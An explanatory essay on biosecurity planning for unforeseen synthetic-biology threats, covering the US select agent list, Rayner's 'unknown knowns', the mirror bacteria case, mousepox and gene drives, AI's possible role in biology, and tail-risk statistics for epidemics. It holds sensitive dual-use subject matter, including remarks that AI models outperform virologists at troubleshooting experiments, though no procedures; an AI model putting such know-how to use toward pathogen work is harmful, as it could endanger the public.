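# Planning for unforeseen threats from synthetic biology

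## What an unknown unknown is, and how biosecurity lists work

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, systems or organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. People in the field work on fuels, medicines, crops and environmental sensors. In *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*, Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) point out that neither "synthetic biology" nor "biosecurity" has a universally accepted definition, so states and organisations can include or exclude lines of research as it suits them.

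Biosafety guards against accidents with biological material, such as a technician catching an infection from a sample, while biosecurity guards against theft and deliberate misuse. Much good laboratory practice serves both purposes, and the US National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) notes that French, German, Russian and Chinese lack a separate word for biosecurity. Dual-use research has a legitimate scientific purpose, but somebody could misuse it to threaten public health or national security. For example, a study of how an infection spreads can help a health ministry plan vaccinations, but it could also help an attacker.

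Governments that want to prevent such harm usually start by naming the organisms and toxins they worry about and restricting access to them. This is list-based control, in which rules apply only to named organisms, toxins or genetic sequences. It suits dangers that somebody has already recognised, but the list cannot include an unknown unknown, which is a danger that nobody responsible for planning has thought to ask about.

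### Why oversight came to rest on lists

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty in force since 1975 that bans biological weapons, restricts agents by purpose and has never listed particular ones. It prohibits holding any biological agent or toxin in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The 1990 US law implementing the treaty was also based on purpose, which made cases harder to prosecute because prosecutors had to prove that a person holding a pathogen did not have peaceful intentions.

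Biosafety already had lists. In 1974 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a classification of microbes by hazard to reduce infections among laboratory staff. The classification was guidance, not a federal requirement.

The National Research Council treats two later incidents as turning points. In 1995 an alleged white supremacist illegally obtained three vials of an inactivated form of the plague bacterium. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged the buyer with mail fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by passing a law requiring the health department to identify dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. In October 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the US mail and killed five people, and Congress extended the controls to possession and use. A list eased the old problem of intent, since the authorities could act against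 anyone who held a named agent without permission, whatever that person meant to do with it.

### The US select agent list

Under two 2002 laws, the US government keeps a list of select agents. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists those that could severely threaten animals, plants, or animal or plant products. Some agents are on both lists. CDC and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly enforce the rules on these agents through the Federal Select Agent Program. The program is one of several layers of US oversight. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) describes it alongside the national biosafety manual and the research guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

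By law, HHS must consider four things before it lists an agent: the effect on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and any other criterion the health secretary considers relevant, including the needs of children. In practice reviewers go into more detail. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) lists fifteen factors, including the case fatality rate and the burden on hospitals. For agricultural agents, APHIS also considers whether listing one would badly hamper research on the disease it causes.

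Once an agent is on the list, anyone who wants to hold, use or transfer it must register. The application lists the agents, the people who will have access, the work and the rooms, and inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. The FBI runs a records check on each person, which is valid for three years, and the programme bars "restricted persons", a legal category that includes fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. Transfers need advance approval. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and violations can bring fines or prison.

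According to its annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024. That year it carried out 196 inspections, barred 18 people, and received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts. Releases include the exposure of a worker inside the laboratory, and none of the 273 led to illness. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days.

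Both departments must review and republish their lists at least every two years, but they have followed that schedule loosely. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002 Biennial Review and Republication* (2012) put into effect only the third review, ten years after the Act. The HHS review that ended in January 2017 left that department's list unchanged. The next round opened for comment in March 2020 and produced final rules in December 2024. In a Federal Register notice (2024), USDA counts the two years from the end of one review to the start of the next, which sets no deadline for finishing a review.

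That last round mostly shortened the list. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* announced the removal of five agents effective January 2025. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from animals and that doctors can treat with antibiotics. CDC had received 335 comments on its 2020 notice, and 286 of the commenters wanted one *Brucella* species removed so that work on livestock vaccines and diagnostics could proceed. People who work with a listed organism have to deal with the rules every day, so they have a reason to ask for its removal, but nobody asks to add an organism that nobody has thought of.

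Regulators still have good reasons to like lists. Laboratories and inspectors can both check an inventory against a list. Clarity matters when the penalties are criminal, because a scientist who misreads the rules may spend heavily on needless compliance or face prosecution. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), three social scientists at King's College London, also report in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* that companies selling synthetic DNA can automate the comparison of orders with a fixed list at almost no cost, although the lists are incomplete. Broader rules draw complaints about vagueness instead. When the US government issued a new policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens in 2026, even some scientists who favoured tighter regulation feared that its wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research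 Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Complying with a list can be expensive, even if checking it is easy. The National Research Council cites an estimate that the rules make select agent research cost two to five times as much per published paper. It can also be unclear which organisms count as a listed species, because organisms vary and scientists modify them. A separate US statute defined the smallpox virus so loosely that a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law, out of concern that it might criminalize work with the smallpox vaccine.

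For unforeseen threats, the bigger problem is timing. Officials can consider listing a new pathogen only after it has appeared and scientists have named and studied it. The National Research Council called the regulations "necessarily backward-looking" for this reason. Listing can then take years. SARS emerged in late 2002. Officials left the virus that causes it off the list in early 2004, partly because restrictions could have slowed research on tests, vaccines and treatments. HHS added it only in its 2012 revision, according to the encyclopedia entry *Select Agent Program*. The delay was deliberate and perhaps sensible, but officials could make that choice only because they already knew about SARS.

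The National Research Council committee concluded in 2010 that nobody could predict an organism's properties, such as its ability to cause disease or spread, from its genetic sequence with the certainty that regulation demands. It found that the only reliable guide to an agent's hazard was actual experience with that agent. A computer could, however, decide whether a new sequence resembled an agent already on the list. The committee therefore judged it reasonable to keep a list of names with clearer boundaries around each one. The main alternative is to base rules on what an organism does or what it is for.

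### The four-part grid

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, popularised the distinction between known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The social scientist Steve Rayner later added the missing combination, the unknown known, which he described as "knowledge that exists somewhere else in society but is not known here".

| Category | Meaning | Biosecurity example |
|---|---|---|
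| Known known | A danger that planners recognise and broadly understand | The anthrax bacterium, a listed agent with its own security rules |
| Known unknown | A question that experts know they cannot yet answer | How dangerous an unfamiliar organism would be, judged from its genetic sequence alone |
| Unknown unknown | A danger that nobody responsible for planning has thought to ask about | Mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses), before scientists alerted planners in 2024 |
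| Unknown known | Knowledge that exists somewhere but has not reached the people who need it, or that they ignore | The hands-on skill that laboratory work demands, which sociologists had documented and policy reports left out |

The example in the third row has to come from the past, because naming a present one would move it to another row.

Rayner thought unknown knowns had a cause besides carelessness. He argued that institutions need a simplified picture of the world in order to act, and that they exclude information that contradicts it, sometimes without noticing. He called this information "uncomfortable knowledge". If he is right, sending planners more information will not always help, because they have reasons not to take in some of what they lack.

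### What policy on misuse left out

Marris and colleagues use Rayner's category to criticise the common belief that synthetic biology is making biology so easy to engineer that terrorists with little training will soon be able to exploit published research. They name three bodies of scholarship that people who hold this belief ignore.

One body of work concerns tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by working alongside others and cannot get from a journal article. Another is the study of innovation, in which historians of the US, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes found that scientific results did not pass smoothly into working weapons, because each stage depended on different teams and on organisations able to hold them together. In the third, researchers argue that danger depends on context, since the same knowledge or material can be defensive in one setting and threatening in another.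 Officials can always fill a gap in a list, but Marris and colleagues argue that no list of things can ever be complete if danger depends partly on who is doing what and where.

Their evidence comes from years of attending scientific and diplomatic meetings, a workshop with British scientists and officials, and a review of the literature since 1999. The term "tacit knowledge" appeared in none of the six influential policy reports they singled out. They also compare two articles by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker. The 2006 article, which did not mention tacit knowledge, had 96 citations, and the 2011 article, which discussed it in depth, had five. The earlier article had five more years to collect citations, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the term's absence from the six reports.

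At the workshop, when sociologists described the obstacles that weapons programmes had met, some synthetic biologists replied that engineering methods would remove them. After security experts raised concerns about misuse, other synthetic biologists emphasised the difficulties. One compared the field to aircraft manufacture, where standard parts have not enabled ordinary people to build an airliner. The importance of skill and teamwork was thus unwelcome in discussions of the field's promise but useful in discussions of its risks. Marris and colleagues think it was just as unwelcome to security bodies, whose work depends partly on the threat being large.

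They conclude that fears about misuse were exaggerated and, more seriously, misplaced. Policy focused on access to materials and on amateurs outside institutions, although US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a professional biologist employed by the Department of Defense. Security experts at the workshop reasonably replied that an exaggerated threat still deserves investigation and that speculative scenarios help test whether existing rules would be adequate.

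It is less clear how far the reassuring part of the argument still holds. Six years later, Trump and colleagues wrote that using the tools of synthetic biology had come to require less money, time and skill. They expected the knowledge needed to keep falling, though they agreed that significant barriers remained for people working alone. Filippa Lentzos co-wrote both papers. The 2014 paper is therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk today, but its account of how relevant knowledge can go unused in a neighbouring discipline does not depend on its estimate of that risk.

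### Unknown to one group, known to another

Rayner's "not known here" applies to the other rows of the grid too, because "unknown" always means unknown to somebody. Even NIH and CDC, which are both part of HHS, differed. Each sorted pathogens into three priority categories, but the National Research Council found that NIH's scheme included some agents that were neither in CDC's scheme nor on the select agent list. NIH's purpose was research and CDC's was emergency preparedness, so they looked at different things.

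The gap between those who know about a development and those who don't is wider outside government. Trump and colleagues give the example of He Jiankui, whose announcement of the first genome-edited babies in 2018 came as a surprise and drew condemnation from leading biologists around the world. A small circle of people had known about the experiment while it was under way, and none of them stopped it.

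A planner facing an "unknown" threat may therefore have either of two problems, without being able to tell which. A specialist somewhere may already understand the danger, in which case the planner needs to find that person and listen. Or nobody may understand it yet, in which case consulting specialists will not provide the answer and the planner needs defences that do not depend on having it.

### Disease X and threats with no known relatives

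Disease X is the best-known attempt to include an unknown threat in a list. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added it to its list of priority diseases for research, alongside diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever. The name is a placeholder for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. It gives funders a reason to pay for work that would be useful against many pathogens, instead of waiting until a new one is identified.

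In the grid's terms, Disease X is a known unknown. WHO knows that the entry is blank and roughly what will fill it, namely a pathogen that spreads among people and makes them ill. COVID-19 fitted this description well. The virus was new, but it was a coronavirus, and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had already set off dangerous outbreaks. Vaccine developers could start from work on those two viruses.

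A wholly unforeseen kind of threat offers no such starting point. In 2006 the federal board that advises the US government on biosecurity raised the possibility that synthetic biology might produce, by accident or design, pathogens unrelated to any current ones. Experts facing a new member of a known family can borrow tests, treatments and expectations from its relatives and correct them as evidence arrives, but if a pathogen has no relatives, they may not know which expectations to drop. Several of the factors that CDC weighs, such as the case fatality rate and existing immunity, can also mislead them, because judging those factors requires an agent that somebody has already studied. The harm might also fall outside Disease X, which covers only human illness, since Trump and colleagues count damage to ecosystems among the possible harms of synthetic biology.

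### Two kinds of early warning

"Early warning" has two meanings in this field. Scientific early warning is an alert that research could lead to a danger that does not yet exist. Outbreak early warning is an alert that something harmful is already spreading. The International Risk Governance Center's *Security for Emerging Synthetic Biology and Biotechnology Threats* describes a 2019 NATO-sponsored workshop that assigned the two to different working groups. One group studied foresight, including how to spot trends and warning signals in a developing technology. Another studied technical tools, including ways to detect a modified organism after its release and trace its origin.

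Scientific warnings and outbreak warnings are based on different evidence and require different people to act, so a country can handle one kind well and the other poorly. A scientific warning is based on an argument about something that has not happened. It is mainly for research funders, regulators and other scientists, who may have years to respond. An outbreak warning is based on sick people, animals or plants, or on traces of an organism in samples, and health authorities may have only days to respond.

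The select agent programme supplies a little of the second kind and, by design, almost none of the first. In 2024 laboratories sent it 1,484 reports that they had identified a listed agent or toxin, for instance while testing a patient's sample. CDC's 2024 proposal would also require reports of any "discovery", which it defines as someone finding a select agent or toxin that they did not know was there. A laboratory that found an organism new to science would not have to report it under that definition.

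## How dangers came to light in research aimed at something else

A research group can work for years towards something dangerous without anyone in it having a reason to notice, even if nobody is careless. Researchers pick an ordinary goal, such as a longer-lasting drug or fewer mice in a wheat field, and recruit people who know how to reach it. The funder chooses reviewers who can judge whether the plan will work. The person best placed to see how the result could do harm may work in a different discipline, and so be on neither the team nor the review panel. A safety officer who checks the project against a list of organisms will not catch the danger either, because the project uses none of them. Nobody then asks about the harm until an outsider happens to raise it or an experiment reveals it.

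The case of mirror bacteria fits this argument best. An Australian mousepox experiment and the invention of a new kind of gene drive fit it less well, so they are useful for testing it.

### What mirror bacteria are

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Life on Earth almost always uses only one of the two. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) cites amino acids, which are nearly all left-handed, and sugars, which are right-handed. Chemists can now make some of the opposite forms, and drug developers want them because the body breaks them down slowly. These single molecules are not a focus of concern for WHO, although it says they may carry some risk.

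A mirror-life organism would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Nobody has made one, though a laboratory might eventually do so. Existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

WHO's main worry is that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and other predators that kill bacteria in the wild. All of these evolved to deal with natural bacteria. Mirror bacteria could then cause life-threatening infections in many species and spread through the environment like an invasive species, perhaps irreversibly. Treatment options would be limited, and WHO thinks protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. WHO sees few benefits in making mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror organism.

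WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, gives a range of ten to 30 years.

### Passing mentions, 1992 to 2019

People had speculated about mirror organisms since Louis Pasteur discovered chirality in the 1840s. The first warning came in 1992, after a team reported making a mirror-image protein. Chemists at Purdue University replied in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life if they escaped from a laboratory, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026, MIT Technology Review). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes their advice that "the synthesisers of life" should consider the matter in detail "before getting started". A 2010 story in Wired also mentioned that a mirror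 microbe could be catastrophic.

Neither mention led to a proper study. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told Ornes that the danger had been almost purely theoretical 20 years earlier, because chemists could make single proteins but nothing close to a cell. It was reasonable to set the question aside in 1992, but nobody seems to have decided when to come back to it, even as the chemistry kept improving.

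In February 2019 the US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, brought some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to a conference centre in Northern Virginia for four days to come up with ambitious projects. Mirror bacteria emerged as a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, remembers that everybody there thought the idea was "cool", and that nobody was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that studies the risk, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that there were no ecologists either. WHO's worry about mirror bacteria centres on immune systems and natural predators, so the workshop lacked the two kinds of specialist most likely to recognise the danger.

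The three accounts of this meeting come largely from Glass's memory, after he had changed his mind about the project. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (DeMarco, 2025) dates the workshop to 2018 and quotes Glass as saying that 80 or 90 synthetic-cell researchers were in the room and none thought the project was a bad idea. Smith, who came to the subject only in 2024, was repeating what Glass had told people. The accounts agree on the main point, that the participants were enthusiastic and raised no alarm.

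Ethicists were present, but an ethicist can help a group decide whether a danger is acceptable only after someone has pointed it out.

Twenty-seven years after the warning in *Science*, NSF awarded about $4 million to a team that proposed, in words Ireland quotes, "to design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. The word "safely" suggests that the applicants had safety in mind in a general way, but this did not help them because nobody had worked out what the hazard was. Public funders in China and Europe were also supporting similar work.

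Glass told Ornes that chemists did not know how much progress biologists had made on building cells from scratch, and that biologists did not realise how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. Anyone who knew about only one field's progress could reasonably think that a mirror organism was still far off.

### How somebody came to ask

The investigation began outside the laboratories doing the work, at Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Around 2016 its staff started compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested mirror life. In 2019, the year of the workshop, the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Ornes reports that the scientists at the workshop knew nothing about the investigation.

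Esvelt became more worried as he read about immunology and how microbes compete, but he was not an expert in most of the fields involved. In February 2022 he described the problem to Relman at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not point to anything. He went home and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists whom he knew well, but none could reassure him. Relman told Ornes that "something about it was new to every person."

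By late 2023 these conversations had turned into an organised attempt to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten all life. The organisers asked experts to find the flaw, and several began by assuming there was one. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, thought at first that mirror bacteria would be no problem, since mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after thinking about how the body first detects an infection. Glass initially thought the danger could not be real. He later said the discussions made him feel ill, because his work of the past 20 years might have been preparing the way for a catastrophe.

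A formal working group formed in mid-2024, chaired by Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak. Its members covered synthetic biology, human, animal and plant immunology, microbial ecology, evolution and biosecurity. That December, after weighing whether a public warning might do harm, 38 scientists in nine countries published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a manuscript of the article, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first. They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that doing so would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

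Kate Adamala, that article's first author, had been one of the four lead researchers on the NSF grant. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* (2025) links her change of mind to talks with ecologists and immunologists. She told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism* (2026), that nobody had confronted her with the danger. She described the realisation as "very gradual", and she told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself. Her experience supports the argument better than the workshop does, since it is easy to name in hindsight an expert who should have been at a meeting. She had a strong interest in the project and gave it up once she had heard from the disciplines it had left out.

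Even after someone began to ask, finding the answer took years. Nearly three years passed between the restaurant conversation and the article in *Science*, and more than five between Esvelt's first funding and publication.

### Mousepox and gene drives

Researchers in Canberra, Australia, wanted to control the plagues of mice that ruin grain harvests. They were trying to turn mousepox, a virus that infects mice but does not make people ill, into a mouse contraceptive. An altered version of the virus was far deadlier to mice than they had expected. When they published the result in 2001, it alarmed biosecurity specialists because mousepox is related to smallpox.

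As the argument predicts, the goal was ordinary and no list had prompted anyone to look for dangers. But the team does not seem to have lacked the right discipline, since one of its leaders, Ian Ramshaw, was an immunologist. Later in 2001 two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the *Journal of Virology* that earlier published research had made the result predictable. If they were right, the missing knowledge was in the literature of a field that the team already knew, and inviting more disciplines might not have helped. Someone would have had to ask beforehand what the worst result might be, and then read the literature with that in mind.

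A gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes to nearly all its offspring, rather than the usual half or so, which lets it spread through a wild population over generations. In 2013 Esvelt, who later investigated mirror life, realised that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could make gene drives much easier to build. One hope was to stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria. He and his colleagues published the idea and its risks in 2014, before anyone had used CRISPR to build a drive in a wild species, because they wanted public discussion and safeguards to come before the experiments.

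The inventors recognized this danger themselves, since a gene drive designed to spread through a population may obviously spread further than intended. Esvelt had looked for the risk from the start but still underestimated it. In 2017 he and the geneticist Neil Gemmell warned that the standard kind of drive was likely to spread well beyond its target, and Esvelt said he had been wrong to suggest it for conservation.

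So the step about the missing discipline holds for mirror bacteria, is doubtful for mousepox and fails for gene drives. In all three cases, though, researchers were pursuing something useful and did not learn of the danger from a list of dangerous agents. Esvelt's part in two of them is also a reason for caution, because he had already thought hard about self-spreading technologies when he began reading about mirror life, and a foundation was paying him to look. Without that combination, the warning might have come later, or from someone who discovered the danger while building the organism.

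### Unknown unknown or unknown known?

Mirror bacteria were an unknown unknown until late 2024 for the officials who plan against biological threats. The label is harder to apply to science as a whole, because chemists at Purdue had published a warning in 1992. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said that in 2000 we would not have imagined a bacterium that could spread across the world and wipe out several species. He overlooked the 1992 warning, in which the Purdue chemists came close to imagining one.

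The 1992 chemists warned briefly of the possibility but did not work through the immunology or the ecology. Immunologists knew how bodies recognise bacteria and ecologists knew what keeps bacteria in check, but neither had a reason to think about an organism that did not exist. Relman asked leading people in these fields and found nobody who had already combined this knowledge to assess the danger.

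The pieces of information were unknown knowns, but nobody knew the conclusion until Esvelt and a few others began to reach it after 2019. It then became an unknown known for officials, because a growing number of scientists knew it but officials did not yet.

In 2019, someone searching old journals could have found the Purdue warning in an afternoon, but NSF would still not have known whether to believe it. Specialists from several disciplines needed many months of argument to settle that.

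Steve Rayner's idea that institutions exclude "uncomfortable knowledge" only partly explains why researchers were slow to recognize the threat. Ornes suggests that the appeal of the science may have hidden it. Adamala, describing that appeal to Zadeh, said that anyone who could build a mirror cell would understand every step needed to make life. Yet when critics presented the case in detail, all the researchers originally funded to develop mirror life signed the warning, according to DeMarco. They had the most to lose, so their acceptance suggests that the profession was not determined to avoid bad news. The published accounts do not make clear whether synthetic biologists before 2019 had dismissed the old warning or never come across it.

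### Pattern, or hindsight and selection?

Three cases are a small sample, and people remember these three because they turned out to involve a danger. Nobody has counted the projects that lacked an important discipline but had nothing wrong with them. There must be a great many, since a workshop of 30 people will always lack experts in most fields of biology. The absence of an immunologist in 2019 stands out in hindsight because the danger turned out to involve the immune system.

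In the early 1970s, by contrast, molecular biologists raised the alarm about their own research. They had learned to move genes from one organism into another, and they worried that an engineered microbe might escape and make people ill. They paused some of the work and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules. The disasters they feared have not happened in the half century since. Zadeh quotes James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complaining that his colleagues were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Including Asilomar makes the pattern across these examples less tidy, since insiders sometimes see a danger early or overestimate it.

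Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that they rank about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. He thinks a mirror organism would struggle to find food and compete with natural ones. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argues that creating such organisms is far beyond present-day science and that an early ban could block useful medicines. Other critics note that certain carbohydrates already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Ireland concludes that most antibiotics would probably fail against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain.

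Relman said at an event reported in CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, from Stanford's centre for international security, that after several years the group had been unable to find a fatal flaw in its reasoning. This is some evidence that the reasoning is sound, since many of the people looking for a flaw had hoped to find one, but it does not prove it. The direct test would be to make the organism, which the group wants to prevent, although some narrower questions about immunity can be studied safely without doing so.

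If mirror bacteria turned out to be harmless, they would no longer be an example of a hidden catastrophe, but they would still be an example of research that went ahead without a thorough risk assessment. Before anyone had made one, public funders on three continents backed work towards a self-replicating organism unlike any in existence. This is in the public record, so it does not depend on memory or on how the immunological dispute is resolved. The case shows that such a failure can happen in well-funded, respectable science, but not how often it does.

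Smith told 80,000 Hours that most strange ideas about catastrophe come to nothing, "but the one in 100 times when it is, that's really important". He was making a point about diligence and did not base the number on a count. If the true rate were anything like that, a funder who took every such idea seriously would spend nearly all of that effort on false alarms. Alexander Titus, a commissioner on the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, objects to spending effort this way. He told Zadeh that mirror life is a "doomsday scenario" that draws attention away from real and measurable threats, and he worries that biosecurity is starting to look like the boy who cried wolf.

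### What an "existence proof" proves

In his 2026 interview, Moulange also called mirror biology an "existence proof" for threats beyond anything people had seen, and added, "There may be more out there." The term comes from mathematics, where an existence proof shows that at least one object of a certain kind exists, but not necessarily how many there are or where to find them.

If the 38 scientists are broadly right, a danger this large went unexamined from 1992 to 2024, despite the many able scientists who might have noticed it. Planners therefore cannot treat the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no danger.

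The single example of mirror bacteria does not show that a second such threat exists, which field it might come from, or how soon it might appear. Mirror bacteria may also be a poor guide to other threats, because they would differ from all known life in one easily described way, and other research may offer few changes as simple and sweeping. The example is also not proof in the strict sense, since nobody has made the organism and Moulange himself calls the outcome "a theoretical possibility".

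Moulange and Smith draw slightly different advice from the case. Moulange says of other such threats that "we must not go looking for them", while Smith thinks people should be on the lookout. They may have different activities in mind. A scientist who invents new dangerous organisms on paper adds to the stock of harmful ideas. A funder who asks immunologists and ecologists about a project already under way is checking something that will go ahead in any case, and that kind of check would have been enough in 2019.

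### Whether AI widens the range of surprises

Moulange also expects artificial intelligence to make unforeseen threats more likely, though he concedes that this is an "almost trite thing to say". His best evidence is a September 2025 report by scientists that an AI model trained on genomes had designed new viruses that infect only bacteria. Many of the viruses worked in the laboratory, and he says some outperformed the best natural ones. He concludes that biological threats could be worse than anything found in nature.

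The result partly supports him. By his own figures, the most unusual of these viruses differed by about 7 percent from anything known, so the model had produced new members of a familiar group. That is a reason to expect surprises within known families, where experts can at least use what they know about related viruses. It is weaker evidence that AI will produce something as alien as mirror life, which people thought of without AI.

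Smith was more doubtful about AI's role in this case, saying in 2025 that design is not the main obstacle to making mirror bacteria and that AI might therefore help less with them than with other biological threats. An AI model would also have almost no data on such organisms to learn from. He allowed that AI agents that do research on their own could speed up the work, and Moulange reports that the Harvard geneticist George Church fears they could lead to mirror bacteria within ten years. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI will remain a design tool or take over much of the experimental work, and AI has been getting more capable of doing experimental work.

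AI may have a larger effect on who can attempt unfamiliar biology. Marris and colleagues were reassured by how much the work depends on hands-on skill, but Moulange points to the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, for which expert virologists wrote questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own areas of expertise, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 percent. A written test cannot measure manual skill, but this one covers much of what people used to learn only from colleagues. A chemist with that kind of help can go further into biology without working beside a biologist, and so has fewer chances to meet someone who would have recognized a danger.

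## Estimating how much has been missed

Mirror bacteria went unexamined for about 30 years, so other dangers may be going unexamined too. No one can count unidentified threats, but a few calculations narrow the range of possible numbers, and researchers have also asked experts for their best guesses.

### What an empty record allows

If a kind of disaster has the same chance, p, of happening every year, and the years are independent, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none has happened in n years of records, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 percent, which is about 3/n. For 50 years without a disaster, the bound is almost 6 percent a year.

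Scientists have been moving genes between organisms for roughly 50 years, and nobody has established that an engineered organism caused an epidemic. That record alone cannot rule out a yearly chance of about 6 percent. Lowering this upper bound to 1 percent would take 300 years without such an epidemic, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 3,000, so 50 years is too short to show that the risk is small.

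The true chance may be far below this upper bound, or even zero. Drug companies use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such an effect look more common than it is.

Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial reports finding none. The same question applies to epidemics. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that HIV had circulated for well over 50 years before anyone discovered it in the 1980s. Even a pandemic that everybody noticed can be hard to classify, as investigators still dispute the origin of COVID-19.

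Changing technology weakens the bound further, because the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. A year when hardly anyone could redesign an organism is poor evidence about the risk in a year when many people can. If only the last ten of the 50 years resemble the present, for example, the bound rises to 26 percent a year. If an important new tool arrived last year, only one quiet year is relevant, and the bound is 95 percent. The record could not include human extinction, however high the risk had been, because nobody would have survived to keep it.

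### When the largest events dominate

Planners also need to know how bad an event could be. Tail risk is the risk from events that are very unlikely and very harmful. Deaths from ladder falls have a thin tail, because a year with 100 times the usual number practically never happens. In a fat tail, the chance of an event falls slowly as its size increases. Statisticians often describe a fat tail with a power law, in which the chance of an event of at least size x is proportional to 1/x^α. The exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare.

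With an exponent of 0.5, an event ten times larger is only about 3.2 times rarer (the square root of ten). Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so each tenfold step in size adds about 3.2 times as much expected loss as the last. The figures below are invented and start from a 10 percent yearly chance of an event that kills at least 10,000 people.

| Deaths in one event | Chance per year (invented) | Expected deaths per year |
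|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 6.8% | 2,200 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2.2% | 6,800 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.68% | 22,000 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.22% | 68,000 |

Somebody who watched this imaginary world for 30 years would probably see a couple of events of the smallest kind and none of the largest. The average yearly death toll over that period would look modest, even though the largest events account for more than two thirds of the expected deaths in the table.

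If the exponent is above 1, each tenfold step in severity adds less to the expected loss than the one before, but if it is below 1, the expected loss keeps growing until it reaches some limit, such as the number of people alive.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million, and the Black Death accounts for more than a third of all the deaths. For epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62, which means that epidemics at least ten times as deadly are only about four times rarer.

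An exponent that low implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped deaths at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020. They stretched the scale so that the maximum lay at infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. The average for epidemics above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. The difference is a rough estimate of how much the historical average misses because the worst events have not happened yet.

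Historians' death tolls for ancient plagues are often little more than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the fit 10,000 times with every toll changed by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics missing. The exponent stayed below 1. They want planners to prepare for extremes, as Dutch engineers did when they based the height of dykes on the highest sea levels rather than the average. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) advises against basing decisions about such risks on an average or a single best estimate, unless there is a real reason to think the case at hand is different.

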